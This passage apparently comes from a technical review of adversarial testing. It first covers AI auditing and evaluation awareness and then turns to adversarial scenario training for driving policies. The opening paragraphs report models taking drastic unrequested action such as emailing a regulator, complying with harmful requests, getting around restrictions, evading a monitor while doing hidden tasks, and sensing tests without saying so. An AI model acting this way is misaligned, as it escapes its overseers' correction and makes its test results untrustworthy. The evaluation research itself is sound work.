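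Realism also changed which failures appeared. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, but in the more realistic ones it raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests in the realistic audits, where the requests were part of routine work. The ordinary audits had therefore exaggerated GPT-5.5's faults and understated those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

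If a failure disappears when testers make a scenario more realistic, the original test's artificiality may have caused it, but the target may also have missed the opportunity to misbehave in the new version. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible actions and rewrote many of the seed instructions, which together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several targets also took less action on their own initiative, partly because the opportunities to misbehave were less obvious and some targets never noticed them. Before counting such a run as a pass, the tester should check that the target opened the relevant file or message.

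An add-on called Dish runs a target coding agent inside a real scaffold, such as Claude Code. This raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The target sees the scaffold's real tools, but the auditor still makes up most of the tools' results, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains. An invented result may contradict an earlier one or misstate a program's output.

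In its recent system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. Similar analysis in the Mythos 5.1 system card found signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words, so a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model did not suspect one.

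Evidence from real use can help show whether mined failures matter. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its employees' work and found about 53% fewer serious signs of misalignment than with GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. Anthropic monitored Fable 5.1's work inside the company and found it getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This low rate is compatible with the 100% rate at the login screens, which were chosen because they tempt an agent to get around a restriction. The monitoring figure may be too low, however, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model, was unusually good at carrying out hidden tasks without alerting a monitor.

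## Retraining on the failures, and what it does and does not fix

After developers retrain a policy on the failures they found, any failure rate, confidence limit or archive from the earlier search still describes the old policy. The new policy may have lost some faults, kept others and gained a few that nobody has looked for.

The old scenarios are still useful as a *regression test*, a set of cases that developers rerun after every change. The set should include scenarios that the old policy passed, and developers should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old policy fails in 40 of 200 scenarios and the new one fails in 20. If the old policy passed 12 of those 20, retraining has fixed 32 failures and introduced 12, but the total falls by only 20.

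A retrained policy can pass the regression test and still have the fault. It may have learned only those particular scenarios, so developers should keep some from each group of failures out of training. It may also pass because its timing has changed. An attacker that replays a recorded path heads for where the old policy would have been. If the new policy drives 1 m/s more slowly for the five seconds before a junction, the car is 5 m short of that place when the attacker arrives, and the attacker may cross harmlessly in front of it. The tester therefore has to run the search again on the new policy. The Go programs described earlier, for example, resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones.

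### Choosing scenarios for a policy that is learning

The best training scenarios are those from which the policy learns most, and these change as it improves.

Rutherford and colleagues' training method, Sampling for Learnability, measures this directly. At regular intervals, it generates a large batch of random levels, runs the current policy on them and calculates p(1 − p) for each, where p is the policy's success rate on that level. It then trains on a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and new random ones until the next measurement.

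AlignADV, the system from Mei and colleagues, replaces the measurement with a prediction. A network estimates p̂, the chance that the current policy will succeed in a scenario, from two kinds of evidence:

- The policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed situations, which Mei and colleagues call its "behavioral fingerprint".
- The actions it would now take at 20 moments saved from an earlier run of the same scenario, with estimates of how good those actions are from the policy's own critics and those of two expert policies.

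Every 25,000 training steps, the program updates its predictions and then samples each scenario in proportion to 1 − p̂.

The network predicted 73% of outcomes correctly. In the 10% of cases where the network was most confident of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Without the fingerprint, this figure was 87.4%, so nearly all of the useful information came from the particular scenario.

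The table compares the two ways of weighting scenarios, for a library that contains one scenario of each kind.

| Predicted success, p̂ | Weight 1 − p̂ | Share of training | Weight p̂(1 − p̂) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% | 0.09 | 26% |

When scenarios are weighted by 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the policy's estimated success rate, the policy trains most on scenarios it never solves, including any that are impossible. Suppose a library of 1,000 scenarios contains 40 impossible ones, 160 that the policy solves half the time and 800 that it solves 90% of the time. The total weights of the three groups are 40, 80 and 80, so impossible scenarios make up 4% of the library but 20% of training. If the policy improves to 90% on the 160 and 99% on the 800, the weights of those groups fall to 16 and 8, and impossible scenarios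 make up 63% of training. If the library had only one impossible scenario, its share after the same improvement would be 4%. This is why AlignADV needs a generator that rarely produces unsolvable attacks.

Learnability gives no weight to impossible scenarios, but it also gives none to solvable ones that the policy always fails, like scenario B in the earlier example. To train on these using this score, developers have to add easier versions, in which the pedestrian steps out half a second earlier or the attacker leaves more room. Once the policy sometimes solves an easier version, it can learn from those successes and may then begin to solve the original.

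SAGE, the adjustable generator from Nie and colleagues, supplies such versions through its intensity setting. As the intensity rises during training, so does the share of episodes that contain an attack. AlignADV increases only the frequency. With t for the current step and T for the length of training, the chance that an episode uses a newly generated attack is

min(0.9, 1.8 · t/T),

which is 45% after a quarter of training and 90% from the halfway point onwards. New attacks join the library, but each recorded scene can have only five, and the program deletes the oldest to make room. A fault that returns late in training may therefore go unnoticed unless the developers keep the old attacks in a separate regression test.

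Training on failures alone could also make the policy worse at ordinary driving. Zeng and colleagues limited generated scenarios to one ninth of the training samples and took the rest from the planner's original data. When Ruan and colleagues retrained a policy on ScenePilot's scenarios, they drew 20% of each batch from a small store of collisions and the rest from collision-free runs.

### New routes and shorter training

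The simplest test of retraining uses new scenarios of the same type. Ruan and colleagues trained a policy on eight routes in each of eight traffic situations and tested it on the other two routes, using about 40 scenes per situation drawn from both ScenePilot and ChatScene. The policy collided in 85.4% of the test scenes before retraining, 7.2% after retraining on ScenePilot's scenarios, and 13.4% after retraining on ChatScene's.

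ScenePilot's lead came from two situations. For lane changes, the collision rate was 12.5% after training on its scenarios and 55% after training on ChatScene's. For unprotected left turns, the rates were 7.5% and 40%. Averaged over the other six situations, the collision rate was lower after training on ChatScene's scenarios (2%, against 6% for ScenePilot's), mainly because the policy learned more from them about avoiding obstacles.

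Ruan and colleagues retrained a separate copy of the policy for each of the eight situations, so these figures do not show that one policy could learn all eight, or that the copy trained on left turns can still change lanes safely. They also evaluated about nine checkpoints from each training run and reported the one with the fewest collisions. Picking the best of about nine results on 40 scenes makes the collision rate look somewhat too low, although they used the same procedure for both generators.

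Mei and colleagues trained one policy on 382 recorded scenes and attacks based on them, then tested it on 98 other scenes. The "tuned" attacks in the table come from the generator they adjusted to propose fewer unsolvable attacks. CAT is the same generator without this adjustment.

| Training scenarios | How the program chose them | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, under attack |
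|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | At random | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT attacks | At random | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Tuned attacks | At random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Tuned attacks | By fixed difficulty ratings | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% |
| Tuned attacks | By the policy's past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% |
| Tuned attacks | By predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% |

The full system did best on every measure. In ordinary traffic, choosing scenarios by predicted failure reduced the crash rate by 3.0 percentage points, and tuning the generator reduced it by 1.2. Results varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so the 1.2-point reduction could easily be due to chance.

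AlignADV also brought the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% after 564,000 training steps, 40.6% fewer than the 950,000 CAT needed. That threshold is favourable to AlignADV, because CAT's final crash rate was 15.95% and it fell below 16% only near the end of its million steps. AlignADV needed 32% fewer steps than CAT to reach more than 75% route completion, and random sampling of the tuned attacks achieved almost all of that reduction.

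The step counts also leave out the work of training the predictor, for which Mei and colleagues ran policies saved at different stages of learning and needed two trained experts. A developer who trains only one policy might therefore save nothing. The saving is more relevant to a company that repeatedly retrains similar policies.

### Other generators and ordinary traffic

A policy may learn the patterns in one generator's attacks instead of a general skill, so a harder test uses attacks from a different generator. Zeng and colleagues ran this test on Diffusion Planner, which learns by copying the safe response in each of their scenarios.

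They trained three copies of the planner on each set of scenarios and tested them on motorway recordings from other periods and places. They generated the test attacks with their own generator and with a rival generator that combines hand-weighted objectives. They also ran the planner on the unedited originals of their own test scenarios to see how it behaved without an attack. The last column shows progress, which is the distance travelled as a share of the recorded driver's distance, compared with the planner trained without added scenarios.

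| Scenarios added to the original training data | Failures, own attacks | Failures, rival's attacks | Failures, unedited originals | Change in progress, unedited originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | – |
| Unedited recordings | 40.5% | 57.7% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Own attacks | 34.0% | 53.4% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Own attacks, longer following gap | 26.7% | 46.5% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
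| Own attacks, longer gap and harder braking | 24.2% | 43.1% | 1.8% | −4.2 points |
| Rival's attacks, longer following gap | 21.7% | 42.5% | 1.6% | −4.5 points |

The basic repair reduced failures by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 4.2) on new attacks from the same generator and by 1.9 points (0.1 to 3.7) on the rival's. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Zeng and colleagues built the test from scenarios in which the published planner or the copy without added scenarios had failed or come close to the attacker. This biases the test against that copy. The comparison with unedited recordings avoids this problem and shows an improvement of 6.5 points (4.5 to 9.4), so the benefit came from the attacks and the responses to them, not just from more motorway driving.

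Changing the example car's response helped far more than the basic attacks had. In the default scenarios, the car typically let the gap to the attacker shrink to 0.84 seconds, or about 17 m at 20 m/s. Zeng and colleagues raised the minimum gap to 1.5 seconds, or 30 m, from shortly after the attack began. With nearly the same attacks, failures fell by a further 7.3 points. The same change to the rival generator, from one second to 1.5, reduced failures by 6.5 points. When a planner learns by imitation, a developer who finds a failure still has to decide what a good response looks like, and that decision can matter more than which generator found the failure.

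The longer gap also made the planner slower, although it failed less often on the unedited originals. On 60 ordinary recordings from its original training domain, its failure rate did not change, and its progress stayed within one percentage point of the copy trained without added scenarios. The experiment covers only cut-ins and braking on motorways, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians or junctions.

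### An attacker that keeps learning

A fixed set of failures becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), therefore updates the attacker and the driver in turn:

1. A traffic model proposes several paths for another vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. The program estimates the return that the driver would get against each path. To avoid running the simulator, it compares the path with the driver's recent paths in the same scene.
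3. It selects a path with probability proportional to e^(−J/τ), where J is the estimated return and τ a setting called the temperature.
4. The driver trains against the selected path.
5. At intervals, the program retrains the traffic model to make paths with a low estimated return more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If two paths have estimated returns of 1.0 and 1.2, an attacker with a temperature of 0.1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the worse path as the better one. At a temperature of 5, it is only 4% more likely to choose the worse path, so its choice is almost random. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best results. With a temperature near zero, the attacker always chose the worst path, and the driver learned less.

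The fifth step uses the same kind of preference training as AlignADV, but ADV-0 favours paths that hurt the current driver, while AlignADV favours paths that an expert can survive. ADV-0's objective includes realism but not solvability, so it can favour a plausible attack that no driver could escape.

Because the attacker lowers the whole return, it can find failures other than collisions, such as a car that stalls at a junction. Including these failures seems to help the driver. When the attacker targeted only collisions, drivers trained against it crashed in 27.0% of tests, compared with 24.0% for the full method.

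ADV-0's developers trained drivers with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested each driver against several attackers. The table gives average crash rates.

| Driver trained on | Recorded traffic | Heuristic attacks | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
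| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 without step 5 | 16.7% | 23.9% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed least often against every attacker, including attackers not used in their training. Even against CAT, they crashed less often than drivers trained on CAT. They also had near misses less often in rare and dangerous scenes from real recordings. When the other traffic could react, their near-miss rate was 63%, compared with 83% for drivers trained on CAT and 90% for those trained only on recorded traffic.

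Even after retraining, the best drivers crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes and more than a quarter of those with an ADV-0 attack. These attackers all work by changing how other vehicles move in the same simulator, so success against several of them does not show that the driver can cope with a hidden pedestrian or a faulty sensor.

The attacker after step 5 is the closest thing to a new adversary in these experiments. When it replaced the attacker that had not been updated, the return of fully trained drivers fell by 2.5%, from 44.6 to 43.5, while the return of drivers trained without step 5 fell by 4.9%. Training against a changing attacker therefore made drivers somewhat less vulnerable to further changes. But this attacker chooses its whole path before the run begins. An adversary that reacts at every time step and is trained from scratch against the finished driver would be a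 much harder test.

### What the mathematical bounds guarantee

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also gives a lower bound on a driver's expected return in real traffic. With J_real for that return, J_adv for the return against the attacker, γ for the discount and V_max for the largest possible return, the bound is

J_real ≥ J_adv − [√2 · γ/(1 − γ)] · V_max · √D.

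D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's traffic and the original traffic model. The idea is that if a driver does well against an attacker whose traffic is close to normal, it cannot do much worse in normal traffic.

The bound is too loose to be useful for driving. With a common discount of 0.99, the term in square brackets is 140. The paper reports a divergence of 0.27 after a long training run. If that is the D in the formula, its square root is 0.52, and the bound subtracts 73 times the largest possible return. Two returns can never differ by more than twice that maximum, so the bound rules nothing out. Even with a discount of 0.9, it would subtract 6.6 times the maximum. A similar bound on safety costs, such as collisions, is also too loose.

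The proof also assumes that the original traffic model closely matches real traffic, including its rare events. This is the most doubtful assumption, because the model learned from recordings that contain few such events. By a separate theorem, the attacker and driver converge to an equilibrium in which neither can improve alone, but only if every update is exact. The working system's updates are approximate because they use a handful of candidate paths and estimated returns. The crash rates in the table are therefore better evidence for ADV-0 than the theorems are.

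### Over-cautious driving

Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenarios make a policy too cautious. In such a scenario, the policy receives a large penalty whatever it does, so it cannot learn a better way to escape. It can learn only to avoid situations in which attacks occur.

Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for crossing a junction safely, −10 for crashing and 0 for waiting. If a share u of crossings end in an unavoidable crash that the car cannot foresee, the average reward for crossing is (1 − u) − 10u = 1 − 11u, so waiting is better once u exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A library with 4% impossible scenarios would be harmless here under random sampling. Weighting scenarios by 1 − p̂ could raise that share to 20% or more, and the car would learn to wait.

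The measured effects are less clear. Training on CAT raised the share of the route that Mei and colleagues' policy completed in ordinary traffic from 73.7% to 75.7%. That share should have fallen if unsolvable attacks had made the policy timid. ADV-0's developers also found a rise, from 69.2% for drivers trained on recorded traffic to 72.0% for those trained on CAT. Tuning out the unsolvable attacks raised Mei and colleagues' figure by another 2.1 points, which fits their argument. But the policy may simply have crashed less, since a crash also cuts a route short.

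Training on avoidable attacks can also make an agent more cautious. Zeng and colleagues' scenarios all had a safe response, but the planner still became slower. Mei and colleagues found that choosing tuned attacks by fixed difficulty ratings, rather than at random, left the crash rate about the same but lowered route completion by 3.4 points.

The most extreme case comes from Ruan and colleagues, who warn that long fine-tuning can produce a "degenerate stopping strategy", in which the car avoids collisions by not driving. They therefore considered only checkpoints that completed more than 30% of the route, because most attacks occur after that point. A car that stops just after the 30% mark could still qualify.

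Some of the improvement probably came from a general change in driving. In the red-light situation, collisions fell from 75% to zero, although the policy cannot observe a car approaching from the side. It may have learned to enter junctions more slowly or at a different moment, which would reduce collisions.

A retrained car may collide less often because it has learned to handle an attack or because it has become overly cautious. Developers can check which by also measuring its speed and progress in ordinary traffic, and by running each attack scenario with the attacker removed. If the car brakes just as hard without the attacker, it has not learned to respond to the attacker. To test the effect of unsolvable scenarios, developers could train several copies of the car on the same solvable attacks, add a different share of unsolvable ones for each copy, and compare how far the copies get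 on an empty road.
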